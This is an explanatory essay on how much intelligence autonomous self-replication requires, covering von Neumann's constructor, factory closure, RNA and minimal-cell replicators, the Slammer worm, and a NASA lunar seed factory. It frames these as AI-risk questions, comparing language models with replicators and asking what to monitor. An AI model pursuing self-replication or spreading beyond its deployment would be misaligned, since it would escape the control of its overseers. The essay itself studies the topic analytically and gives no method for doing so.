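# How much intelligence autonomous self-replication requires, and what that means for risk

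## What is self-replication, and where could intelligence come into it?

Self-replication is the process by which a thing brings about copies of itself. Bacteria and computer viruses do it, and since the 1940s mathematicians and engineers have worked on how a machine might do it. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a program of a few hundred bytes, copied itself onto computers around the world. No factory has ever built a second factory without people's help. Intelligence doesn't explain the worm's success, because it had hardly any. It had a ready supply of running machines, electricity and network cable, all of which other people had paid for.

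A *replicator* is anything that brings about copies of itself in a suitable environment, and the environment can do much of the copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, repeats a suggestion that a page of text is a self-replicating machine if it sits among photocopiers. It adds that a page with a $50 coupon on it might replicate better than a dull one, because more people would help copy it. *Autonomous replication* is the narrower case in which copying continues from one generation to the next without a person's help. The coupon page doesn't qualify, because someone has to operate the photocopier.

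Self-replication is also easy to confuse with growth, self-improvement and evolution. A factory that adds machine tools to its own floor is growing. It has replicated only when there is a second factory that could build a third. A program that rewrites its own code to run faster is improving itself, and it may never make a copy. Evolution requires copies that differ, offspring that inherit those differences, and an environment where some variants do better than others. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, use separate names for machines that only make faithful copies, machines whose descendants can evolve, and machines that copy themselves and also manufacture other goods.

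Evolution among self-replicating copies can solve problems that no single copy solves. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray developed in the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and copying errors introduced variation. Taylor and Dorin report that small parasitic programs appeared, which could not copy themselves and instead used their neighbours' code, a method no programmer had written. Freitas and Merkle would rather keep evolution out of manufacturing machines altogether, and they consider replicators that cannot pass on variations safer.

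### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann developed the first rigorous theory of self-replication. His 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata* began from an apparent contradiction. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced elaborate organisms from simple ones. Yet if machine A builds machine B, A must contain a full description of B, plus the equipment to act on that description. It seems to follow that A should be more complicated than B, and that each generation should be simpler than the last.

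Another, older objection to self-replicating machines is that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy. If the description is part of the machine, it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's answer was an imaginary machine in a reservoir full of loose, floating parts. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough. The machine contains a constructor, which builds any device from these parts when given its description. It also has a copier, which duplicates any description, and which von Neumann compared to a machine that duplicates punched tape. A controller switches the other two on in the right order. D stands for these three devices together, and T(D) for a tape that describes them. Replication then goes as follows.

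1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads T(D) as instructions and builds a new D. The new machine has no tape yet, so it cannot replicate.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates T(D) mark by mark without interpreting any of it.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate tape into the new machine and cuts the machine loose.

There are now two copies of D + T(D) instead of one. The machine avoids the regress by using the tape twice, first as instructions and then as plain data. T(D) describes only D. It doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates whatever is on the tape. The argument isn't circular, because the design of D is complete before anyone writes the tape for it.

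Living cells work in much the same way. They read their DNA to make proteins, and separately copy it for their offspring. If the machine's description also includes some other device F, the machine builds an F each time it copies itself. If an accident then alters the part of the tape that describes F, the descendants inherit the alteration and can still replicate.

The machine can do this without understanding what it is making. In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) describe how the machine picks up a part and checks whether it is the one specified on the tape. If not, it throws the part back and tries another. They write that the machine follows the instructions "without really understanding what it is doing".

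### A threshold that moves with the parts

Von Neumann argued that a machine above some minimum level of what he called complication can make its equal, or even something more elaborate. A machine below that level can make only machines simpler than itself, so its line eventually dies out. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a later mathematical paper, formalizes this idea. It ranks each machine by its power to generate others, and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring and that a threshold of rank exists.

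Von Neumann had no good estimate of where the threshold lies. He guessed at millions of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple types, and said the number would depend on how one defined a part. He designed one self-replicating machine in detail, as a pattern of cells on a grid. With its tape, it takes up roughly 200,000 cells, and according to Taylor and Dorin, nobody got a version of it running on a computer until 1995.

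The NASA study illustrates why the definition of a part matters so much. In one example, industrial robots stand in a long row, and all but the first are missing a single fuse and are otherwise complete. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up and can do the same for the next. This technically meets the definition of replication, though nearly all the complexity was already in the row. At the opposite extreme, the study describes a hypothetical machine that could copy itself from a hot gas of all the elements, and would need instructions down to the last atom.

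Freitas and Gilbreath therefore treat replication as a continuum. They suggest measuring it by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the replication, which grows as the surroundings become more disordered. For von Neumann's grid machine, they give about a million bits. Humans fall somewhere in the middle. They estimate that the human genome contains about 10<sup>10</sup> bits, while specifying a body's weight of randomly mixed atoms would take about 10<sup>28</sup>, and a highly ordered planet makes up the difference.

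The physical replicators built so far depend heavily on their surroundings. Laboratory robots have assembled copies of themselves, but from ready-made modules and in rather special surroundings. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse recognized this problem in 1967. He used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything the surroundings have to provide, from raw materials to finished parts and tools. He thought a replicator's autonomy depended on how complex a frame it needed. Taylor and Dorin note that Zuse was nonetheless willing to leave the control system in the frame, as the most practical way to start, and admitted that this made "self-replicating" a doubtful name.

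Von Neumann's threshold applies to machines that pass on a general ability to build. His constructor can build anything that the kit of parts allows, including machines quite unlike itself. A critic quoted by Freitas and Merkle calls this "absurdly overkill" if the aim is only self-replication. The threshold therefore sets no minimum complexity for worms or crystals. It is also a threshold of complexity, and a machine can reach it without thinking.

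### What the reservoir leaves out

Von Neumann's theory assumed a ready supply of fairly advanced parts and left out fuel, repair, and how the first machine came to exist. Anyone building a real replicator has to work out where all of this will come from. Engineers use the term *closure* for the share of what a replicator needs for a copy that it can make or obtain by itself. Freitas and Merkle divide closure into matter, energy and information.

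*Matter closure* concerns materials and parts. Humans fall slightly short of it because they have to get vitamin C from food, while most other vertebrates make their own. This is why components that a self-copying factory would have to import, such as microchips, are called "vitamin parts". *Energy closure* concerns power in the right form. A robot mower lacks it because it depends on a wall socket, whereas the grass it cuts makes its own fuel from sunlight. *Information closure* concerns instructions and control. A tomato seed carries the instructions for another tomato plant. A factory under remote control lacks part of its information closure, no matter how many of its own parts it makes, because some of its control comes from outside.

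*Are self replicating machines feasible* sets the standard for a fully self-replicating factory at nearly 100% on all three counts. The factory must make all its own components and all the tools it uses to make them. It can still use ore and sunlight from outside, provided it can gather them without someone delivering them.

Freitas and Merkle say an artificial system can reach full closure in matter and energy. Their proof is the set of all factories in the United States, which together evidently produce more factories. Critics have objected that this system includes people. The reply is that a system which produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether or not people steer it. That is fair for matter and energy, but the factories are not an example of autonomous replication, because a very large number of workers and managers supply the judgement. For information closure,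 Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which run without supervision but get all their matter and energy from somebody else's hardware. Only living things come close to closure in matter, energy and information at once.

### Intelligence before release and after

A process can be complex without being intelligent. Complexity is how much there is to specify, and intelligence is the ability to solve problems. For example, a fertilised egg has no brain to direct its development, yet it follows a very long set of genetic instructions and builds one.

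A replicator may draw on two kinds of intelligence. *Design intelligence* is the problem-solving done before its release by people, evolution or another AI. *Operating intelligence* is the problem-solving the replicator does itself as it copies, spreads and survives. Slammer's author did nearly all the problem-solving before its release.

The discussion after von Neumann's lecture raised the question of how far the first kind can stand in for the second. The biologist Paul Weiss objected that a machine can withstand only the errors its builder expected, whereas a nervous system recovers from injuries that nothing could have prepared it for. Von Neumann disagreed, saying that a designer has to foresee only the general types of error. If a circuit works as long as every resistor stays within 10 per cent of its proper value, it will survive any disturbance that keeps to that margin, however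 ingenious the experimenter. Similarly, armour plate stops a shell below a certain force even if nobody had thought of the kind of gun that fired it.

He also gave an example in which a machine makes one error in 10<sup>10</sup> operations and a problem takes 10<sup>12</sup> operations. The machine will make about 100 errors, so its answer is worthless. Suppose instead that three such machines run side by side, and after every operation any two that agree overrule the third. The trio goes wrong only if two machines err on the same operation. The chance of that is 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> for each operation and 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> over the whole problem, or about one in 33 million, even though none of the machines is any cleverer than before.

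So margins and redundancy, fixed in advance, can account for much of what looks like resourcefulness. Weiss still had a point about what happens outside the margin. When a resistor drifts too far, the circuit cannot compensate, and a replicator in a similar position must either find a new solution on the spot or stop copying.

Operating control comes in degrees, from a *fixed program* through *feedback* and *trial and error* to *general problem-solving*. The fullest early treatment is *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982) by von Tiesenhausen, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. He accepted that a self-copying factory could in theory run on a fixed program if its surroundings were completely specified and never changed. For less predictable surroundings he added feedback, which works like a thermostat. The control system compares signals from the machinery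 with a stored model of how the factory should be running, and corrects any mismatch until the factory is running normally again.

He proposed a second system for events outside the factory. It would sort them into a limited number of standard situations, each with a ready response, and ignore signals below a set threshold so that trivial events did not swamp it. Some of its memory would start out blank and fill up from experience. This blank memory brings the design close to trial and error, in which a system tries things and keeps what works without needing to represent why it works. Evolution does the same across a whole population, even when every individual runs a fixed program.

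General problem-solving means reasoning through a situation that nobody planned for, and *general intelligence* is the ability to do so across many fields, as people can. Von Tiesenhausen made this level optional. He used it to direct a whole field of factories, but left it out of the individual units and barred it from the routines that kept each factory running. He thought the lower levels "should suffice" for most uses. He called the design a first approach, and no one has built such a factory, so his assumption that surprises would be rare is untested.

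There are two ways to explain why the worm succeeded and the factory has not, and they have different implications for AI risk. The first is that replication becomes dangerous only with general intelligence. A replicator that does serious harm will run into shortages, security barriers and people trying to stop it. Any fixed set of methods will eventually fail, so this explanation implies that we should monitor how well AI models handle unfamiliar problems.

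On the other account, replication depends mainly on *logistics*, which means getting enough materials, energy, money and machines to where the copying happens, on time. If that is right, a stupid replicator with plentiful resources around it will replicate faster than a clever one with few, and the main thing to monitor is which resources are freely available.

The two ingredients are harder to separate than they look, because a clever enough replicator could earn the money or design the part it lacks, and a clever enough designer could make most of that work unnecessary. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where one ingredient is plentiful and the other is nearly absent.

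## How simple can a replicator be?

Wooden blocks can replicate if someone cuts them to the right shape. In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, the physicist, made two kinds of block, A and B, from plywood or vulcanite (a hard rubber). They put several of each in a channel, where the blocks could slide but couldn't get past one another. When someone shakes the channel, loose blocks bump together but never join. But if the channel also holds two blocks hooked together, loose blocks that hit the pair tilt into position and hook up in the same way. The shapes allow two kinds of pair, A-B and B-A, and each kind makes only copies of itself.

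Freitas and Merkle put the full description of the blocks at 364 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. The two shapes have 26 corners in total, each corner has two coordinates, and a coordinate accurate to 1% takes 7 bits. Nearly all of this describes blocks that the Penroses had already cut. The hooked pair adds only one bit, the choice between A-B and B-A. The surroundings supply the finished blocks, the channel and the energy of the shaking.

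Most of the thinking went into the shapes of the blocks. Freitas and Merkle quote the mathematician Edward Moore, who built a copy of the set, advising anyone who thought it looked easy to try designing the two blocks themselves. Lionel Penrose later developed a more elaborate version with hooks, levers and a blocking device, in which a linked pair picks up two more units, one at a time, and the group of four then splits into two pairs.

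At about the same time, the chemist Homer Jacobson did something similar with a model railway. A pair of cars on a siding detected suitable cars passing on the main line and switched the points to send them into the next siding, where they formed a second pair. Taylor and Dorin report Jacobson's observation that living things are complicated arrangements of simple parts, whereas models like his are simple arrangements of complicated parts.

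### Replicators made of simple parts

RNA replicators are closer to living things. RNA is a chain molecule related to DNA. Its units, called nucleotides, come in four kinds, so each position in the chain takes 2 bits to specify. Qβ, a virus with RNA genes, has about 4,500 nucleotides, or 9,000 bits. It carries instructions for its coat and for an enzyme that copies its RNA. The cell it infects supplies the materials, the energy and the machinery that reads those instructions.

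In the mid-1960s the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman gave this virus's RNA much richer surroundings, a test tube with a ready-made supply of the copying enzyme and a steady flow of loose nucleotides. Within seventy generations, strands of only 220 nucleotides had replaced every other kind. They had lost the instructions for the coat and the enzyme, and kept little more than the stretch that the enzyme needs to recognize. Freitas and Merkle point out that these strands copied themselves very quickly in the tube but could not have survived outside it.

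Origin-of-life researchers would like to remove the enzyme as well, by finding an RNA strand that copies itself. Some ribozymes (RNA molecules that work like enzymes) already replicate, but *RNA Synthesis by in Vitro Selected Ribozymes for Recreating an RNA World* notes that they do so by joining large fragments with a fixed sequence. Somebody has to provide those fragments, rather as somebody had to provide the robots that needed only a fuse.

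The smallest candidate so far that builds from short pieces is QT45, a ribozyme of 45 nucleotides, or 90 bits, from Philipp Holliger's group in Cambridge. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*. To copy itself, a ribozyme has to build its complementary strand, which is like a photographic negative, and then use that strand as the template for a new copy. QT45 carried out both steps, but in separate reactions, each with a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days in ice.

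The researchers had to supply chemically activated pieces three nucleotides long and a short primer to start each new strand, and they had to adjust the salts and acidity carefully. For the second step, they also supplied the complementary strand. The main obstacle in that step is that a strand and its complement tend to stick together, which stops both from working. The researchers got round this by adding one ready-made piece of six nucleotides.

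QT45 isn't a self-sustaining replicator yet. Half of its molecules break down in about 117 days under the team's standard conditions, so a typical molecule would fall apart long before it had produced a replacement. Its copying is also error-prone. Each nucleotide in the complementary strand is right about 94% of the time, and only 10.9% of the full-length strands were perfect. In the team's model, less than 0.5% of a population would be working copies at this accuracy, compared with about 12% at 97.4%, which another ribozyme has reached.

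Gianni and colleagues found QT45 by putting about 10<sup>13</sup> random sequences through 18 rounds of selection, with some deliberate mutation along the way. This was trial and error on a huge scale. Nobody worked out the sequence by reasoning, and the only intelligence involved was that of the people who set up the search.

### The smallest working cell

A cell needs far more genetic information than a strand of RNA does, since it makes its own enzymes and its own machinery for reading genes. Craig Venter's laboratory made JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with an artificial genome, by removing every gene it could from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a natural bacterium that already had few genes. According to *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism*, 473 genes remained, fewer than in any known natural cell that replicates independently. A slightly larger relative,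 JCVI-syn3A, has 543,000 base pairs of DNA. At 2 bits per base pair, that is about 1.1 million bits, about 12,000 times as many as QT45 has.

Even this cell cannot make many of the molecules it needs. *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* explains that it has to absorb complex nutrients instead. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, the researchers kept a close relative in a rich broth with a serum substitute at 37 °C. A different broth would give a different minimal genome, because which genes are essential depends on what the broth supplies.

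Freitas and Merkle cite the physicist Christoph Adami's remark that the genome of the natural parent species represents nearly a million base pairs of complexity in our nasal passages. In most other places it represents almost none, because the bacterium can't live there.

The minimal cell is also an example of building without understanding. When its makers published it, they couldn't give a specific function for 149 of its genes, and *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* still counts about 15% as unexplained. They had found out which genes mattered by removing them and observing the effect on growth. The design came from evolution, and the trimmed version copies itself more slowly than the original. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that it doubles in two to three hours instead of one.

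### A worm of 376 bytes

The Slammer worm of January 2003 was about 360 times smaller than the minimal cell's genome. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its size as 376 bytes, or about 3,000 bits. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

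At the initial rate, a single copy would have become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The worm took longer because its copies increasingly hit machines that already had it, and because they filled the network connections they were using. After about three minutes, it was sending out more than 55 million copies of itself a second across the internet, and large parts of the network had no capacity left.

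The Slammer worm carried an exploit for one flaw in Microsoft's database software and a routine that picked addresses at random. Everything else it needed was already in place, including tens of thousands of machines that still had the flaw six months after Microsoft released a fix. Each copy sent itself out as fast as its host's connection allowed, without checking which machines were vulnerable.

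Because of programming mistakes in Slammer's routine for picking addresses, any one copy could reach only part of the internet. This hardly mattered, because different copies started from different points and together they covered nearly all of it. In a 2003 journal article, *Slammer Worm Dissection*, the same team judged the worm author's skill "decent, but not remarkable" and found that much of the code came from an exploit somebody else had published.

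A fixed program like this cannot adapt to changes in its surroundings. Slammer's traffic was easy to recognize, and within an hour many sites were blocking it. A more adaptable worm might have disguised itself. But Moore and colleagues found that Slammer had infected almost every machine it could in about ten minutes, long before the blocking began, so the blocking did not limit its spread and its inability to adapt made very little difference.

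### The argument from bit counts

Freitas and Merkle used sizes like these to argue in 2004 that replication is much simpler than intelligence. Their argument has five premises.

1. *Replicators have short descriptions.* The simplest self-copying programs take 16 to 808 bits. A wide variety of mechanical, biological and software replicators take at most 10<sup>12</sup>. The human genome nominally takes 6 × 10<sup>9</sup>, and Freitas and Merkle think it might compress to under 10<sup>8</sup>.
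2. *Human-level minds need much more memory.* One low estimate is 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits for everything a person can consciously recall. If each connection between brain cells stores one bit, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, and some estimates go as high as 10<sup>20</sup>.
3. *A gap remains even on a very low estimate for minds.* The astronomer Carl Sagan reported the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a million well-arranged bits might be enough for a true intellect. That is still three to five orders of magnitude more than the simplest self-copying programs. Minsky didn't recall making exactly this claim, and later suggested a few hundred megabytes.
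4. *Replicators need much less computing power.* Designs for medical robots the size of a cell call for 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second, while matching a human brain would take perhaps 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>.
5. *Evolution produced replicators long before intelligence.* The first ones may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed. Human-level intelligence took at least another 3.5 billion.

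They conclude that "replication appears to be a rather simple activity when compared to intelligence". Adding AI to a replicator would make it far harder to design, so early replicators would have none unless AI was a main aim. They also forecast that people would probably build basic "multifunctional" replicators, which can make other goods as well as themselves, long before they could build an AI.

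Freitas and Merkle's argument also depends on the unstated premise that the number of bits in a thing's description is a fair guide to how hard the thing is to make. The replicators above give several reasons to doubt this.

### What a bit count leaves out

The 16-bit program is LIST, a one-line command for an early home computer, the Commodore PET. LIST displays whatever program is in memory, and here that program is only the command LIST, so it displays itself. Freitas and Merkle credit a ninth-grade student with noticing this. The 808-bit program is 101 characters of the programming language C, which a compiler must translate before a machine can run it. Neither count includes any of the software or hardware that makes the program work. Fire spreads with no stored instructions, so by this measure it would be the simplest replicator.

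Freitas and Merkle knew about this problem. Elsewhere in the same book, they warn against the "Fallacy of the Substrate", which means describing a replicator without saying what it feeds on. If we apply that warning to their own comparison, we can learn very little about what replication requires in general from its smallest figures, such as the two bytes for a command on a working computer.

They also count replicators and minds differently. For humans as replicators they use the genome, the description that starts development, and for humans as minds they use the contents of an adult brain. But the same genome produces both the body and the brain, given a womb, food and an upbringing. If we counted minds as Freitas and Merkle count replicators, human intelligence would also fit into less than 10<sup>8</sup> bits. The large gap between the two figures is partly due to this difference in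 counting.

Description length is also a poor guide to competence. The Code Red worm of 2001 was about ten times as long as Slammer and spread roughly a hundred times more slowly, yet it infected more than 359,000 machines, probably more than Slammer did. Spiegelman's shortened RNA did better than the full virus in a test tube but would have done much worse anywhere else. Success in these cases depends on how well the replicator fits its surroundings, which its length doesn't measure.

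A bit count also doesn't measure the work of finding the right bits, and a low count may mean that intelligent designers had already done most of that work. QT45 can be written down in only 90 bits, but finding it took a search through trillions of molecules. Slammer was 3,000 bits long, but its author borrowed an existing exploit for a flaw that the security researcher David Litchfield had discovered the year before.

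The fact that replicators came before intelligence in evolution is weaker evidence than it seems that replication is easier to achieve. Natural selection can act only on things that already replicate, so replicators had to come first even if replication had been harder. Engineers don't have this restriction and can build an intelligent machine that has never copied itself.

### A language model in the same space

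Language models pose the clearest challenge to the bit counts, one that Freitas and Merkle could hardly have foreseen in 2004. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long file of numbers. A small model with one billion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or two gigabytes. That is less than their figure for the 2003 version of Microsoft Windows, and about one-sixtieth of the 10<sup>12</sup> bits they allowed for the most complex replicators.

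The gap in computing power has narrowed too. Such a model needs roughly two operations per weight for each word or piece of a word it produces, or about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second at ten pieces a second. This is still more than their most demanding medical robot would need, but hundreds of times below their usual range for a human brain.

A model of this size is far less capable than a human mind, but it can follow instructions and attempt problems in many fields, so some general problem-solving ability now fits in the space they set aside for replicators. As with the two-byte program, the bit count understates what the model depends on, because it leaves out the chips, the supporting software and the enormous amount of computing used in training.

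Their conclusion holds at the lower end of the scale. The small model is about five million times the size of Slammer, which could have done nothing useful with it. Even without a general theory of how many bits a mind takes, the blocks, the virus and the worm show that a replicator in the right surroundings doesn't need to carry any AI.

### Why the forecast failed

By 2026 AI models could solve unfamiliar problems across many fields, but no one had built a machine that makes both itself and a range of other goods from raw materials. Freitas and Merkle had expected such a machine to come first.

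The forecast was right about simpler replicators, which came long before any capable language model. The Penroses' blocks date from 1957, and Freitas and Merkle trace self-copying software back to the 1960s. These replicators relied on finished parts or working computers in their surroundings. The forecast was wrong about machines that would have to make their own parts. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020 that they saw no obvious reason in theory why a machine couldn't gather its own materials and build its own offspring, but that major engineering challenges remained.

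Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reported that a useful self-replicating system would be less complex than a Pentium IV, an ordinary computer processor of the time. The same article called it incredible that no such system existed 23 years after NASA's study. Complexity alone doesn't seem to explain the delay. Chip makers could mass-produce the more complex processor because they had specialized factories and suppliers for everything that went into it. A self-replicating machine would have to include much of that manufacturing capacity itself or have someone else provide it.

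An older estimate suggests that assembly is a small part of the work of self-replication. In 1961 the engineer Marcel Golay considered a machine that builds a copy of itself entirely from parts supplied in bins. He estimated, as quoted by Freitas and Merkle, that it would need to make only about 1,500 yes-or-no choices. Even if his figure was too low by a factor of a thousand, the instructions would fit on an old floppy disk. The estimate leaves out the work of making the parts and supplying them to the machine.

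The failed forecast doesn't show that replication is harder than intelligence, because the order in which technologies arrive depends partly on which ones people fund. AI companies have spent enormous sums on chips, electricity and data, and nobody has spent anything comparable on a self-copying factory. AI also had rich surroundings, including a mature chip industry and a vast amount of human writing to learn from.

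Intelligence could still matter to factories despite this failure. A sufficiently capable AI might redesign the machine to need fewer kinds of parts, or find ways to make parts that engineers now have to buy. But it would still need ore, furnaces and machine tools to carry out the plan.

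## What must a factory be able to make in order to copy itself?

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team spent ten weeks working out what a fully self-copying factory would have to contain. They designed it for the Moon, where human workers would be expensive and in danger. Any factory there would eventually wear out or use up the minerals around it. Freitas and Gilbreath, who edited the team's report, describe one that could build its own replacement without a construction crew.

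### The 100-ton seed

The team produced two designs. In one, each factory builds three complete copies of itself and then switches to making goods. The other, which Freitas developed from his earlier work, starts from a *seed*, the first set of machines from which a self-replicating factory grows. The factory can enlarge itself, build new seeds for other sites, or make goods.

The seed weighs 100 metric tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Unpacked, it covers a disc 120 metres across and draws 1.7 megawatts from solar panels. It was meant to make 100 tons of its own components a year. A much lighter seed would have needed a different design, because some equipment doesn't shrink well. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a ton, and the seed has two that weigh 1.25 tons each.

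| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Help the robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into floor slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, bury the waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Extracts elements and makes process chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | Casts, cuts and finishes parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | Puts parts together and maintains the machinery | 6.1–7.2 |
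| Central computer | Runs the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |

These figures add up to between 63 and 146 tons, so the 100-ton seed is a round number within a wide range. The total leaves out the electronics plant, which the report elsewhere estimates at 7 tons.

After landing, robots put up a small solar array, set out the first beacons, level the ground and start building the floor. The whole factory takes a year to get running. From then on, mining robots bring soil to the chemical plant, fabrication machines turn the extracted elements into parts, and other robots assemble the parts into new machinery.

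The team kept fabrication simple by choosing four of the roughly 300 methods in industrial use. The factory casts parts in plaster moulds, trims them with a laser, deposits metal vapour to make thin sheets, and draws melted rock into insulating thread.

### Can it make everything, in time?

The team also devised a procedure for checking whether a design can copy itself. Engineers list everything in the factory, from whole machines to minerals, including the equipment for transport, inspection, storage, repair, computing and power. They ask three questions about each item.

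1. *Qualitative closure:* can the factory make every kind of thing on the list?
2. *Quantitative closure:* can it make enough of each?
3. *Throughput closure:* can it make them fast enough to finish the copy on schedule?

If an answer is no, they add a machine, change the design or allow more time. Any new machine also goes on the list, so they have to start checking again. When no gaps remain, they go through the design once more to remove excess capacity.

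The factory passes the first check for hydrogen but nearly fails the second. The Moon's soil contains so little hydrogen that processing 4,000 tons of soil a year would yield at most about 200 kilograms. The team plans to use 95% of that for water, ammonia and various acids, which leaves 5% for spills. Freitas and Gilbreath admit that one major leak could put the whole factory at risk.

The third check is speed. The team assumed that a typical part weighs 100 grams, so a 100-ton factory has about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds. Their casting robot makes around 100 parts in a batch. To cast a million parts in a year, it has to finish a batch every 52 minutes, or a part about every 30 seconds. They thought this was feasible because most parts would be simple or have a ready-made pattern. A robot that took five minutes per part could make the same parts, but it would need more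 than nine years.

The team never applied the full procedure to parts, because compiling a complete parts list would have taken tens of thousands of hours, even for a simpler system. They argued instead that the factory's methods could produce all the common types, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes. That makes parts closure plausible, but checking only common types could easily miss an unusual component that nothing in the factory can make.

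### Filling a gap opens others

The chemical plant shows how one requirement leads to others. The factory needs aluminium, iron, silicon and other elements. The team chose to extract them by dissolving soil in hydrofluoric acid, which separates the elements well and doesn't require very heavy equipment. This choice had several consequences.

- The acid attacks ordinary pipes and tanks, so the factory has to make a special carbon steel or a protective lining.
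- The acid turns the metals into fluorides. Converting these to pure metal takes sodium, so the factory needs equipment to make sodium from molten sodium hydroxide.
- Making more of the acid takes fluorine, which on the Moon comes mainly from a mineral called fluorapatite. Releasing the fluorine takes sulphuric acid.
- Making sulphuric acid takes sulphur and a catalyst. The usual catalysts contain platinum or vanadium, which are rare in lunar soil, so the team proposed iron oxide or powdered ceramic.

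The chain ends because the plant can recover sulphur from its own waste and already produces iron oxide. The team kept tracing requirements until every new one was already on the list. The final list had 18 elements, 12 types of mineral and 11 further process chemicals.

A chain like this may never end. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the list of parts stops growing if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one part that the factory doesn't yet have. Otherwise, it grows forever.

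Even when the average is below one, it strongly affects how many kinds of part the factory must make. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires *m* new kinds on average. If the new kinds require others at the same rate, the total is 1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …), which equals 1,000 / (1 − *m*). The total is 2,000 kinds when *m* is 0.5, 10,000 when it is 0.9, and 100,000 when it is 0.99. Engineers can lower *m* by reusing the same few machines and standard parts, but nobody has measured it for a real self-copying factory.

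Freitas and Gilbreath also report a more optimistic argument from von Tiesenhausen and a colleague. All existing machines contain a finite number of parts, which take a finite number of operations to make, so a finite set of machines can make them all. This is correct, but that set might be as large as all of modern industry.

### Why the last few per cent cost so much

The scarcest element a factory uses can determine how much soil it has to dig. Freitas and Zachary measure the amount with an *extraction ratio*, the kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of new factory. For a single element, the ratio is its share of the factory's mass divided by the product of its share of the soil's mass and the fraction the plant recovers. If an element makes up 1% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it, the ratio is 0.01 / (0.001 × 0.93), or about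 11.

The factory can extract all its elements from the same soil, so the element that requires the most soil determines how much it must process. The NASA design, which uses 18 elements, would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for every kilogram it built. A factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would have to process 2,984 kilograms. Both designs could get more than 90% of their mass by processing no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram built, so most of the digging is for the last few per cent.

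Extra digging also slows copying. Freitas and Gilbreath mention an earlier design that would extract 84 elements from asteroid material and take 500 years to make one copy. A self-copying factory therefore needs a much shorter list of materials than existing industry uses, even if some of its machines work less well as a result.

A factory could instead import the vitamin parts, which might include ball bearings and precision instruments as well as microchips. Studies from the late 1970s estimated that a factory in space could supply 90 to 96% of its own needs by mass. At 96%, the mass shipped from Earth falls by a factor of 25.

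But those studies covered factories that made other goods, and making a whole factory is harder. Freitas and Merkle point out that the NASA team itself aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, in a factory with its own chip plant. No one has demonstrated 96% closure for a factory that copies itself, so the figure is best treated as an assumption.

When engineers list vitamin parts, the parts a self-copying factory would have to import, they usually name microchips first. Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher Friedman's observation that making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. They put the ratio of equipment to product at about 35,000 to 1. NASA's chip plant would have taken up 7% of the seed's mass, and it was designed to make the chips of 1980. The chips that AI models now run on are much harder to make.

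Chips weigh so little that, for the first few factories, importing them is clearly cheaper than making them. Making them would require putting chip-making equipment in every copy, or at least in enough copies to supply the rest.

Freitas and Merkle think the problem would be smaller for machines that build with individual molecules. They describe a tiny robot arm made of about four million atoms in roughly 50 parts. It would weigh only about 50 times as much as one of its parts, and in theory it could place enough atoms to match its own mass in four seconds. The arm is still only a design, so this is an argument about what might be possible, and it is little evidence about factories that use furnaces and lathes.

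### How small imports become large ones

Even a small import requirement doubles every time the number of factories doubles. Suppose a 100-ton factory has 96% closure and can make one copy a year, as can each of its copies. Each copy needs 4 tons of imported vitamin parts. After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, and the 1,023 new ones have needed 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tons of imports. That is about 41 times the mass of the original factory, and about half of it has to arrive in the final year.

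Now suppose that the supplier can send only 40 tons a year, enough for ten copies.

| Year | Factories with unlimited imports | Imports needed that year (tons) | Factories with 40 tons of imports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 26 |
| 7 | 128 | 256 | 46 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 76 |

The limit makes no difference for the first four years. From the fifth year on, the factories can add only ten copies a year, however many there are, so growth is linear instead of exponential. If each factory wears out after 20 years, the number of factories levels off at 200, because the ten new ones each year only replace ten old ones.

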